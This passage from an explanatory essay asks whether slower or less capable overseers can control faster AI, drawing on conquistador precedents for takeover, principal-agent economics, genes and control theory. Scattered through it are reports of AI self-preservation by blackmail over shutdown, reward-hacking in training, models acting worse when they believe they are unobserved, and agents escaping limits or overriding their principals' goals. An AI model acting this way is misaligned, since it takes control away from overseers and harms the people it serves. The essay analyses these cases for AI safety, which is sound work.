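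Hinton's comparison of AI to aliens doesn't depend on speed either. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract of a talk, he sets out to explain why the public is not more scared of an AI takeover, and argues against the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce likely words without understanding them. By "alien" he mainly means that these systems are minds. At a 2025 event recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the main advantage he claimed for them was one of numbers, since many copies of one network can learn from different data and share what they have learned. In a talk of the same title at MIT in May 2026, he also discussed how people might live alongside superintelligent AI, according to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026). Six months later he complained to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence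 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that too little effort was going into that problem. He said a superintelligent AI that saw people as an obstacle "could easily get rid of us".

### What happened in Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Nobody has met any aliens, so predictions about such a meeting have to be based on other evidence. Hawking used colonial history. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, recalls Hawking's warning in 2010 that, judging by the history of humankind, a more advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy us. Hawking expressed a similar fear about AI in 2014. Comparing AI to aliens in this way applies a conclusion from the conquest of the Americas to computers, without adding any evidence about aliens.

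Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist who writes about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has criticised forecasting alien contact from stories like those of Columbus and Cortés. People who do this usually rely on popular versions, which leave out much of what decided the outcome.

Some writers apply the same history to AI without bringing in aliens. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, makes the fullest attempt in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), published by AI Impacts. He was answering people who thought an AI system could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explained that he considered this too simple a model of how conquests work.

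Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage in his own palace, and fled the capital with heavy losses when its people rose against him. In May 1521 he returned for the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He promised peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue, captured the emperor and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, even though some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

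Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to better technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have taken Mexico with Cortés's equipment, even if they had trained with it. The cunning came from experience. Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century building forts and taking ports around Africa. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might similarly look less like a war between people and robots than like a war among people, in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge.

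Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI risk, replied that the main cause was disease. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor, his heir and much of the court before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war was a fight over the succession. One account he quoted puts the eventual Inca losses at 60 to 90 per cent of the population. Europeans had no such help in Africa, where they did not conquer comparable societies until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo answered that the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered after a 90 per cent loss, and that Afonso won without any plague. According to a commenter, they disagreed about how much power an empire loses when nine-tenths of its people die. Kokotajlo thought it loses about nine-tenths, while Barnett thought it loses nearly all, because nobody is left to pass on orders. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos", then withdrew it after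 reading three history books.

Another commenter quoted a military historian who considered the result "wildly overdetermined". Disease, steel, horses, ocean-going ships and disciplined formations would each probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. The historian thought American armies were thousands of years behind in military technology, and that old inventions such as pikes and metal axes mattered more than guns.

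If that is right, the conquests of Mexico and Peru provide little evidence for cunning, because the Spaniards could have won without much of it. Afonso's victories seem to be better evidence, though the same historian argues that no other ships in the region could beat Portuguese warships. The sources are also a problem. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that Spanish writers infantilised the native population to excuse what they had done to it. Their stories of gullible emperors support Kokotajlo's explanation, but conquerors had a motive to write such stories whether or not they were true.

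None of these explanations involves faster thinking. The Spaniards and the people they conquered had the same kind of brain, so *k* was 1. The Aztecs had two years between the landing and the final assault, which was ample time to deliberate. They and the Incas misjudged what the Spaniards wanted and were willing to do, which is a failure of understanding rather than of reaction time. Pizarro's ambush did leave his victims almost no time to respond, but only because they hadn't seen it coming. Deception can shorten an overseer's time to react at any value of *k*.

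Speed might still matter indirectly. If a lead in weapons came from thought alone, a civilisation at *k* = 1,000 could build up a thousand years' lead in one year. But the Old World's lead also came from many failed attempts at smelting metal and from breeding many horses, and faster thinking does not shorten the time a horse takes to mature.

The closest thing to a slow overseer in these stories was a Spanish colonial governor, who could think as fast as Cortés but was a sea voyage away from him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. By the time the force landed, Cortés held the emperor and was ruling the Aztec capital through him. He marched to the coast, defeated the force in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army.

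### Newcomers that people build

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the alien comparison in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), an essay in his series on "otherness" and control. He thinks the comparison appeals to a reasonable fear but is far from a conclusive argument, partly because people build the AIs themselves. He also asks how people should treat such newcomers, a question that is easy to overlook when imagining an invasion.

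Unlike people awaiting an alien fleet, AI developers can delay the arrival, as the 2023 letter proposed, and can try to choose AI's goals. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a statement of values it calls a constitution, and Amodei hopes this will give the model a stable, good character. Hinton, who wants AI to have something like a mother's instincts towards people, told CNN (2026) that making it care about us might be possible "because we're still in control".

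At the 2025 event, the interviewer asked Hinton about the view of Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, that people would have to design bad intentions into these systems. Samuel told Wiener something similar in 1960. Hinton replied that an agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, just as somebody travelling from Switzerland to North America has to get to an airport. Getting more power and staying switched on are useful subgoals for almost any purpose. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's conclusion that an AI could come to want to get rid of people even if no bad actor is involved.

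Amodei thinks that people who call such power-seeking inevitable mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He thinks real models are messier than that argument assumes, with a range of humanlike "personas" learned from human writing. But he agrees that training can go wrong in unintended ways. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, then began behaving destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed the problem by telling Claude instead that cheating was welcome because it would help the researchers understand the environments.

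Unlike the Aztecs facing Cortés, an AI developer can retrain the mind it is trying to control. Anthropic did this after it noticed that a model had a character it did not want and worked out a cause.

An AI system that has learned from human writing shares our languages and many of our ideas, so it is less mysterious than an alien would be. Its training text also describes many kinds of human misconduct. Hinton's main example at the 2025 event was a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. He said that nobody had trained it to do this and that it had picked up the idea from text on the internet. Amodei describes a laboratory test of this kind, in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown, and leading models from other companies often did the same. He also worries that science fiction about rebellious AI could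 teach a model to expect that it will rebel.

Kokotajlo was impressed that Cortés won while knowing almost nothing about Mexico, whereas a language model starts out knowing a great deal about the people who made it. This difference can make AI more dangerous than the historical comparison suggests.

AI also arrives in stages, unlike an alien fleet that lands once. Companies release one model after another, and overseers can learn from the weaker ones as far as the stronger ones resemble them. Overseers can also examine and alter a model's internal workings, a power people would be unlikely to have over alien visitors. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse, which means that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already recognised some of its tests as tests. Amodei expects unpleasant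 surprises to be especially likely when AI goes from being less powerful than people to being more powerful, because it then has many more ways to hide what it is doing. Yudkowsky thinks that a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing.

Finally, people own the computers that AI systems run on, so an owner can pause a system, as the keepers in the last section could. People couldn't do this to an alien, which would bring its own brain. But AI systems have many owners, and Amodei worries most about the least responsible of them. An AI system can also affect things beyond its owner's computers. Constantin mentions AI agents that escaped limits set by OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

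### When a comparison counts as evidence

An argument by analogy starts from a case whose outcome is known and claims that a new case is similar in whatever produced that outcome. No one knows the outcome of any alien arrival, so the versions in The Independent and TIME can explain a worry but cannot show that it is likely to come true. The analogy is still useful as an explanation, because the unanswered email makes it obvious that a problem can be both distant and urgent, which is hard to get across with a definition of superintelligence.

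A vivid analogy causes trouble when people use it in place of missing evidence. At the 2025 event, Hinton compared people developing AI to the owner of a very cute tiger cub. But a kitten is just as cute and grows into a cat, so the owner can't tell from cuteness which animal they have. Someone who expects AI to turn out well could choose the kitten with as much justification. Deciding between the two requires looking at the blackmail tests and the argument about subgoals, and the tiger comparison adds nothing to them. Someone who notices that companies train AI to be helpful, and that customers stop using products they can't trust, might instead compare AI to a new employee.

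*AI is Like…*, a literature review of metaphors for AI, warns that framings and analogies can strongly influence how governments regulate it. For example, a minister will think of defence if they picture AI as an invasion fleet, but of references and a probation period if they picture it as a talented employee.

Giving up comparisons altogether would be too strict. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so every forecast about one relies on a resemblance to something. Even extrapolating a trend assumes that the future will resemble the past few years. A comparison also lets two people quickly find where they disagree, as long as they say which features they think matter.

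The conquests are better evidence than the aliens because they happened. Cortés's conquest is enough to refute the claim that a small force can never conquer a much larger one without overwhelming resources, but it is much less useful for estimating how often such conquests happen. Kokotajlo did test his theory in a small way. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that he would find a third such conqueror in the same period, and then found Afonso. But he was looking for a success, and a fair count would include the many attempts that failed and the centuries in which Europeans did not conquer the African interior.

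Even a complete count of conquests would be little help with the narrower question of speed, because both sides thought at the same rate in every conquest. Evidence about speed has to come from cases where one party thinks or reacts faster than the other, including cases where the slower party stays in charge.

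## When the less capable party keeps control, and when it does not

Cases of a slow mind controlling a fast one are hard to find, so writers usually discuss a broader group, in which one party controls another that is cleverer or better informed. Geoffrey Hinton thinks there are almost no examples even of this. He said on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that evolution had put a lot of work into letting a baby control its mother, "but that's about the only example I know of", as quoted by ZME Science.

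### A mother and her baby

Hinton gave the same example to Ben Lazarus of The Spectator, but qualified it. He said that a mother's brain makes it hard for her to bear her baby's crying, that she cares a great deal about the baby's welfare, and that the two are much closer in intelligence than people and future AI will be.

He has since turned the example into a proposal. In August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he said developers should stop trying to dominate AI and give it something like maternal instincts instead. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He also told a conference in Toronto that AI systems would have to care more about us than about themselves (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

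A baby can control its mother without understanding her or keeping up with her, because she is attached to it. A mother who thought a thousand times faster would still want the crying to stop, so attachment is an attractive model for how a slower mind could control a faster one.

But the baby controls very little. It can summon food, but it can't prevent a vaccination or choose where the family lives. Hinton seems to accept this. He wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", TechCentral.ie reports, because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. People who took up his proposal would be giving up control in exchange for care. (TechCentral.ie also calls the metaphor sexist, since it assumes that care is feminine.)

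A mother's care has limits too, which the biologist Richard Dawkins describes in passages of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that the blogger swap reproduces in *Book Notes* (2021). At some point a mammal mother leaves more descendants by weaning her infant and saving her resources for later children, and sometimes by letting a runt die. If a parent bird feeds whichever chick screams loudest, every chick gains by exaggerating its hunger. Maternal instincts evolved because mother and child share genes. An AI system shares no genes with us, so its developers would have to train it to be attached to us, and they would want that attachment to be more dependable than a mother's.

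### LeCun's clever employees

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, thinks it is common for less intelligent people to lead more intelligent ones. In a post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that most people have no trouble leading others who are smarter than themselves, and that political, business and military leaders often have smarter staff and advisers. The smartest person in a company isn't automatically the boss, and The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". His argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak, since he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain.

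LeCun is right that less capable people often control more capable ones. A minister can control a brilliant adviser because he can dismiss her, she needs the salary, other advisers would notice if she misled him, and the police would remove her if she refused to leave his office. Nearly all of this depends on other people about as clever as she is, so the minister isn't controlling her alone. Where the surrounding institutions are weak, clever subordinates do take over. Generals in many countries have overthrown the presidents they served.

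The adviser also thinks at the same speed as the minister. If she spends a week on a memo, he can read it in an evening. If she thought 1,000 times faster (*k* = 1,000), she could write about twenty years' worth of memos in that week.

LeCun also predicts that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit". That would differ from the minister's control over his adviser, who obeys because of her job and the law. LeCun and Hinton disagree less than they appear to, because both want to build the right motive into the machine. Both proposals fail if training produces a different motive.

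### Slaves, subjects, gorillas and ants

Two Guardian readers suggested other counterexamples in their letters, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025). Rachel Withers called Hinton's difficulty "a strange outbreak of aspect blindness" and urged people to be realistic about how little they control. George Burt raised slavery and political oppression.

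Slavery is a strong counterexample to the idea that intelligence decides who is in charge. Enslaved people were as intelligent as their owners, and many were more so, yet slavery lasted for thousands of years. Owners kept control through force and law. They could whip or sell a slave, and courts and patrols returned runaways.

Wiener thought slavery contradicted itself because owners want slaves who are both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient, and nobody can fully be both. In his example, a clever Greek slave must often have steered his Roman master's decisions, though the master could still have sold him. An overseer who approves every plan an AI system proposes without following the reasoning would be in much the same position, able to stop the system but with little influence over what it does.

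Dictators also rule over many people who are cleverer than they are. They use force, and they keep their subjects from acting together, which works because someone who would join a revolt of millions won't start one alone. Preventing coordination may work less well on AI, because copies of one system could predict each other's decisions far better than a dictator's subjects can.

Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", from *Human Compatible*, is the standard example of a less capable party that lacks control. Gorillas and humans share ancestors, and the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. A gorilla is much stronger than a person and can react about as quickly, but it has no law, wages, weapons or allies to use against us. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than a thousand because people chose to protect them. The case is good evidence about what happens to a less capable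 party with no means of control, but people are better placed because they build the machines and own the computers.

Some parasites steer their hosts despite an extreme difference in intelligence. Hinton himself brought up Covid in the Spectator interview but dismissed it because the virus makes no decisions and is "not in charge". That seems fair for Covid, but the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* does steer the ants it infects. An infected ant leaves its usual trails, climbs a plant and clamps its jaws onto a leaf or twig. It dies there, and the fungus grows out of its head and scatters spores on the ants below.

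The fungus has no brain, so it can't have outwitted the ant. It evolved over many generations to exploit a weakness in the ant's body that the ant can neither notice nor repair. A slow overseer could in principle control a fast mind through such a weakness. But ants don't look for cures, whereas humans do and have produced vaccines against new viruses within a year. A fast mind would be at least as resourceful as humans.

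### Children who have to hire adults

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child has no trusted adult to ask and must choose someone to run the company using only interviews and work trials that the child designs. Some candidates are honest, some will say whatever pleases the child, and some plan to take the money, but all of them can do well in the child's trials.

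Robin Hanson reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar case in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He imagined a twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He argued it was far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing a smarter agent, or if all the available agents became smarter. He suspected the child would do better.

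Some child kings lost the throne to the adults governing for them, and others kept it. Edward V was twelve when he inherited the English throne in April 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to be protecting him, had taken the throne by the end of June, and nobody saw the boy again after that summer. Louis XIV became king of France at four. Cardinal Mazarin governed for him for most of the next 18 years, including during a civil war, and Louis kept his crown.

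Mazarin was surely as clever as Richard, so cleverness doesn't explain the difference. Richard was a royal duke who could become king, whereas Mazarin, an Italian-born cardinal, could not, and his position depended on the young king and the king's mother. Mazarin still made himself one of the richest men in Europe. Hanson's child can survive a clever agent who depends on the child's success, but Cotra's child can't tell which candidates depend on it.

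### Hiring someone who knows more

Economists call a hired party the agent and the hiring party the principal. The principal-agent problem arises when they want different things and the agent knows or does something that the principal can't see. Anything Mazarin collected beyond the pay he would have needed to do the job is an agency rent.

A small example shows where rents come from. An owner hires a manager for a project. If she works hard, at a cost to herself of 10, the project succeeds with probability 0.8. If she shirks, it succeeds with probability 0.4. The owner sees only the result, so he pays her a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. She works if

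0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

which means that *b* must be at least 25. Her expected pay is then 20 for work that costs her 10, and the other 10 is her rent. If the owner could watch her work, he would pay only 10.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the owner. He expects 60 after paying the manager's bonus and 40 if he pays nothing and lets her shirk, so hiring her is still worthwhile even though he can't watch her. If shirking instead succeeds with probability 0.6, the result is weaker evidence of her effort. The bonus then has to rise to 50 and her rent to 30, so the owner would do better to let her shirk.

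The owner could also reduce the rent by demanding a deposit of 10, which would eliminate it in the first version, or by having several equally good managers bid for the job.

Hanson used this theory against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured targets, such as profit or few complaints, that match what people want less and less. Some of the systems also seek influence for its own sake, until people lose control. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency failures and found no support for it in the economics. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when more is hidden, when results are noisier, when agents are hard to replace and when agents can coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents make them worse. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson describes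 as infinitely smart, and the agents' rents are still modest.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument and put it to several economists. They found that the models usually make both the agent and the principal perfectly rational. After an extensive search, they knew of only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent.

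Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose instead that the manager in the example can, unknown to the owner, fake a success at no cost to herself, in a way that later costs the owner 1,000. Faking guarantees her the bonus of 25, while honest work leaves her 10 on average, so the bonus meant to make her work now rewards her for faking.

Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, said that results like this follow so directly from the assumptions that few economists bother to study them. He warned against taking the literature as evidence that such results can't happen. A commenter objected that real working relationships are full of things the employer hasn't thought of, so if this mattered much, models that left it out would explain real firms badly. The objection is reasonable for firms, where a human manager's options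 are roughly those the owner would have in her place, but an AI system's options may not be so limited.

The models also work only if somebody enforces the contract, which the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thought was the main weakness in Hanson's argument. The manager's bonus works only because the owner can refuse to pay it. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would promptly stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. Another commenter doubted this, since people might notice too late or decide the losses were small enough to tolerate. That doubt seems right, because people keep using software that often fails them. Even a perfect court can enforce only what the contract covers, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that human contracts usually leave something out, such as what happens if a crop of peas is rotten.

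Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he expected ordinary agency rents, not unusually large ones, to gradually make AI systems rich and influential. He thought the danger would come later, if there was a conflict. Principal-agent theory is little help in understanding that stage. As Carlier and Davidson put it, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the loss isn't an agency rent. They thought bodyguards who killed their kings might be a closer comparison than ordinary employees.

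None of these models represents how fast each party acts, but speed can matter by limiting how much an overseer can check. If he can just check every decision of an agent as fast as himself, he can check only one in *k* decisions of an agent *k* times faster. If he picks decisions at random and always recognises cheating when he checks, deterring it takes a penalty of at least *k* times the agent's gain. For a gain of £10, that is £1,000 when *k* = 100 and £10 million when *k* = 1,000,000. Penalties that large will not deter an agent that has little to lose, and they come too late if a single undetected decision can do irreversible harm.

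Researchers have started applying principal-agent theory to real AI agents. In a 2023 abstract posted under Hanson's article, S. Phelps and R. Ranson reported that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers recently coined new names for some deceptive strategies that economists had already defined. Shared definitions are useful, but they don't settle whether a human principal could enforce the terms of an agreement with an AI agent.

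### Genes and the brains they build

Genes are the best natural example of a controller that is much slower than what it controls. They act by directing protein production, and Dawkins notes that they take months to build an embryo. When an owl swoops, a mouse has a fraction of a second to move. A human pregnancy lasts about a hundred million times as long as a human reaction. This is a ratio of delays and not a value of *k*, because genes don't think. Some genes respond within minutes or hours, but that is still too slow to help the mouse escape.

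Dawkins explains how genes can still govern behaviour by retelling *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction novel by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. A civilisation 200 light-years away wants to spread its culture to other worlds. It would have to wait 400 years for a reply to each order, so it repeatedly broadcasts one long message with instructions for building and programming a giant computer. People on Earth build the computer and run the program. The computer almost becomes dictator of the world before the hero destroys it with an axe.

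The Andromedans couldn't direct the computer and didn't know it existed. They had to put everything it would need into the message, without knowing what sort of planet it would be on. Detailed orders would have been useless, so they had to send a decision-maker that could learn about its surroundings.

Dawkins compares genes to the programmer of a chess program. The programmer can't list the right move for every position because there are too many, so he writes in the rules and some general advice, such as not leaving the king unguarded. The program then plays without him. Genes likewise build a brain, equip it with general strategies, and take no part in its moment-to-moment decisions.

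In people, much of this advice takes the form of feelings. Sweet food tastes good, heights are frightening, and parents usually love their children. Hinton's mother and baby are an example, since the baby's crying works only because genes have built a mother's brain that responds to it. Genes also build fast safeguards against the brain's decisions. Someone can decide to stop breathing, but within a few minutes a reflex makes them breathe, or they faint and start breathing again. Hunger is a weaker safeguard, since hunger strikers have starved to death.

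The arrangement has worked well. Animals with brains have been reproducing for more than 500 million years, through ice ages and mass extinctions.

Contraception is the best-known case in which genes lost control over human behavior. Sexual desire reliably led to children until people worked out the connection and invented effective ways to have sex without getting pregnant. In a note to a later edition, Dawkins remarked that people rebel against their genes in a small way every time they use contraception. The combined effect is no longer small, because women in more than half of the world's countries now have too few children to replace the population.

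Natural selection can correct this only slowly. People who want children for their own sake will tend to have more of them, and if the desire is partly inherited, it will become more common. But the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago. Selection has hardly had time to begin, and people may well change their circumstances again before it has much effect.

People escaped their genes' control through intelligence, not quick reactions. Brains evolved because animals needed to react quickly, but flies react faster than people and have not developed contraception. People developed it by reasoning about how reproduction works and passing on what they learned, and natural selection was too slow to counteract it.

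People who learn all this don't feel obliged to have more children. They understand what sexual desire evolved to do and still prefer their own aims. Similarly, an AI system could know exactly what its developers intended and not want to do it.

In other ways, the comparison is too gloomy. Genes don't choose limits or foresee anything, so they control brains only in a loose sense. An AI developer can anticipate the equivalent of contraception, test for it, and retrain a system in weeks instead of waiting thousands of years for selection. On the other hand, evolution involved trial and error across enormous numbers of animals, and most failures harmed only the animal concerned. Developers can recover from failures while their systems are weak, but they may not get a second chance once a system can do irreversible harm.

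### Tool or agent

AI researchers disagree about whether people will control such systems. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in or study machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that others overstate the danger of catastrophe, and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

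Overall, 35 per cent of respondents agreed that we can always turn AI systems off, and 51 per cent expected AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. But 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many of those who think we can always turn AI systems off must share this view.

Field suspects that people doubt the danger partly because they are unfamiliar with safety research. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) well, 15 per cent agreed about the off switch, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about overseeing it, so their worry could explain their familiarity with the research. Participants also read a short article partway through the survey, and none of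 the articles clearly changed their minds.

The two clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied. There were about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work.

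*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds on Field's division and collects individual experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. It puts LeCun at zero and Hinton at about 50 per cent, though Hinton gave 10 to 20 per cent on Radio 4. These estimates are too rough to support many conclusions. Field's statement about the off switch also doesn't specify how fast the system would be or how long someone would have to reach the switch, so two experts could give opposite answers even if they agreed about every particular machine.

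## What control theory says about slow controllers

Whether a person can reach an off switch in time depends on how fast the problem grows and how long they take to react. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a process on course, gives an exact relationship between the two. Engineers developed it for machines such as motors and aircraft, which can't reason about their operators, so its results need checking before anyone applies them to minds.

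### Growth during a delay

Suppose that a process has strayed slightly from its course and that the deviation feeds on itself, as an unpaid debt grows by earning interest. If it grows at rate *a*, then during the overseer's reaction delay *D* it multiplies by

e^(*aD*),

where e is about 2.718. The overseer keeps control only if the deviation is still small enough to correct at the end of the delay. Because *D* is in the exponent, doubling the delay squares the factor, so tenfold growth becomes a hundredfold.

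Balancing a stick upright on the palm is a familiar example. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model it as an upside-down pendulum on a moving cart. If the stick is light, a small lean grows exponentially at a rate of about √(*g*/*l*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is the stick's effective length, which is two-thirds of its real length. For a 1.5-metre stick, the rate is about 3 per second, so the lean nearly doubles during a delay of 0.2 seconds. For a 15-centimetre stick, the rate is about 10 per second, and the lean grows sevenfold in the same time. Leong and Doyle think 0.2 seconds is probably too fast for a person and give 0.3 seconds as typical. With that delay, the lean grows by a factor of 2.6 for the longer stick and nearly 20 for the shorter one.

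Short sticks are harder to balance than long ones, as anyone can confirm with an extendable pointer. Weight hardly matters. Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, though it is much more tiring to hold.

They also prove that, in the worst case, balancing amplifies the person's visual errors by a factor of at least e^(*aD*), whatever rule the brain uses to move the hand. A cleverer person with the same delay faces the same limit, so in this model better thinking can't make up for an overseer's slow reactions.

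Where the person looks also matters. By the formula, the minimum amplification for someone with a 0.3-second delay rises from 2.6 to 15 if they watch a point halfway up the one-metre stick instead of its top, and can't see the top even peripherally. It rises only to 3.8 if they watch the top of a stick half as long, which falls faster. An overseer who watches the wrong thing may therefore be worse off than one whose problem grows faster.

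None of this applies to a stick that hangs from the fingers, because gravity pulls it back towards the vertical. A slow overseer can usually leave a self-correcting process like this alone.

### What a hundredfold speed-up does

If the process runs *k* times faster while the overseer's speed stays the same, the growth rate of any drift in the process is *k* times higher. At *k* = 100, a drift that used to double in a week doubles in 1.7 hours.

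Suppose a program copies itself without permission, and the number of copies doubles every week. The overseer can delete at most 100 copies a day. Deletion keeps up only while fewer than 100 new copies appear each day, so the overseer must start before there are 100/*a* copies, with *a* measured per day. The table starts from one copy and shows what happens as the program copies itself faster.

| *k* | Copies double every | Copies after one day | Most the overseer can still clear | Time until that number |
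|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 days | 1.1 | 1,010 | 70 days |
| 10 | 17 hours | 2.7 | 101 | 4.7 days |
| 100 | 1.7 hours | 20,000 | 10 | 5.6 hours |

When the program becomes 100 times faster, the overseer's time shrinks by a factor of 300, because the copies multiply faster and the overseer falls behind at a lower number of them. At *k* = 100, hiring enough people to delete 1,000 copies a day instead of 100 would give the overseer only another 5.6 hours. Once the limit has passed, this overseer cannot reverse the damage, even though deleting any single copy is still easy.

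The example assumes that the program never has to wait for the outside world and that the overseer can't simply pause every copy.

A long delay can do harm even when the deviation wouldn't grow by itself. Someone in an unfamiliar shower turns up the hot tap, feels no change, turns it further and gets scalded a few seconds later. Sandberg's example is a boat that sways from side to side if the person steering reacts too slowly. He argues that control often appears or disappears suddenly as a controller's speed crosses a threshold. He says self-driving cars became possible in natural surroundings in 2006, when computers became fast enough.

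### Enough information, in time

An overseer also has to keep track of the state of the process. Suppose a deviation lies within a range one metre wide, and the range doubles every second. One yes-or-no answer each second, such as whether the deviation is in the left half, cuts the range back to one metre. With fewer answers, the uncertainty grows without limit, however well the overseer steers.

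The data-rate theorem generalises this. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, ask how little information can flow before no method of coding and control can stabilise a system. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter also proved general versions of the theorem, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). For a linear system, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect, the condition is

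*B* > log₂ *m*₁ + log₂ *m*₂ + …

Here *B* is the number of bits that reach the controller each time step, and each *m* is the factor by which one independent deviation grows per step. Deviations that shrink by themselves add nothing to the sum. If three deviations grow by factors of 2, 4 and 8, the controller needs more than 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits per step.

The minimum rate can be very low. To track a drift that doubles every week, an overseer needs just over one bit a week, or just over 100 bits a week at *k* = 100. Even at *k* = 1,000,000, the minimum is only about 1.7 bits a second, which any telephone line could carry. But a real system may have thousands of independent drifts, and each adds to the total. The minimum also applies only if every bit is one the controller needs and the controller knows how the system behaves. If the controller is unsure of the system's properties, the necessary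 rate depends on that uncertainty too, as *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) explains. Still, *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that works over a limited link even when the system grows unpredictably.

More information doesn't cure delay, as Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, show with a formula that combines the two. Suppose that a deviation multiplies by *m* each step, that disturbances add up to one unit per step, and that responses arrive *n* steps late. The best possible controller can then keep the worst deviation down to

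(1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^(*n*−1)) + *m*^*n* / (2^*B* − *m*).

The part in brackets comes from delay alone. If the deviation doubles each step and the delay is five steps, a controller that gets two bits per step can't keep the worst deviation below 47 units. With ten bits per step, it can limit the worst deviation to 31 units, but no number of bits will reduce it further.

Advance warning helps far more. If the controller learns of each disturbance early enough to cover the delay, the worst deviation falls to 1/(2^*B* − *m*), which is half a unit with two bits and a thousandth of a unit with ten. A cyclist can steer round a rock visible from 50 metres away, but may crash on an unexpected bump before having time to think.

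### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early writer on cybernetics, stated a law about the range of responses a controller needs. In this law, "variety" means the number of different states or actions available. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives the example of a system with ten states, whose controller must be able to respond appropriately to each.

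Ashby's law also has a numerical form, which *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) sets out. The number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With 1,000 disturbances and ten responses, at least 100 outcomes are possible. If only one outcome is acceptable, the overseer will sometimes fail.

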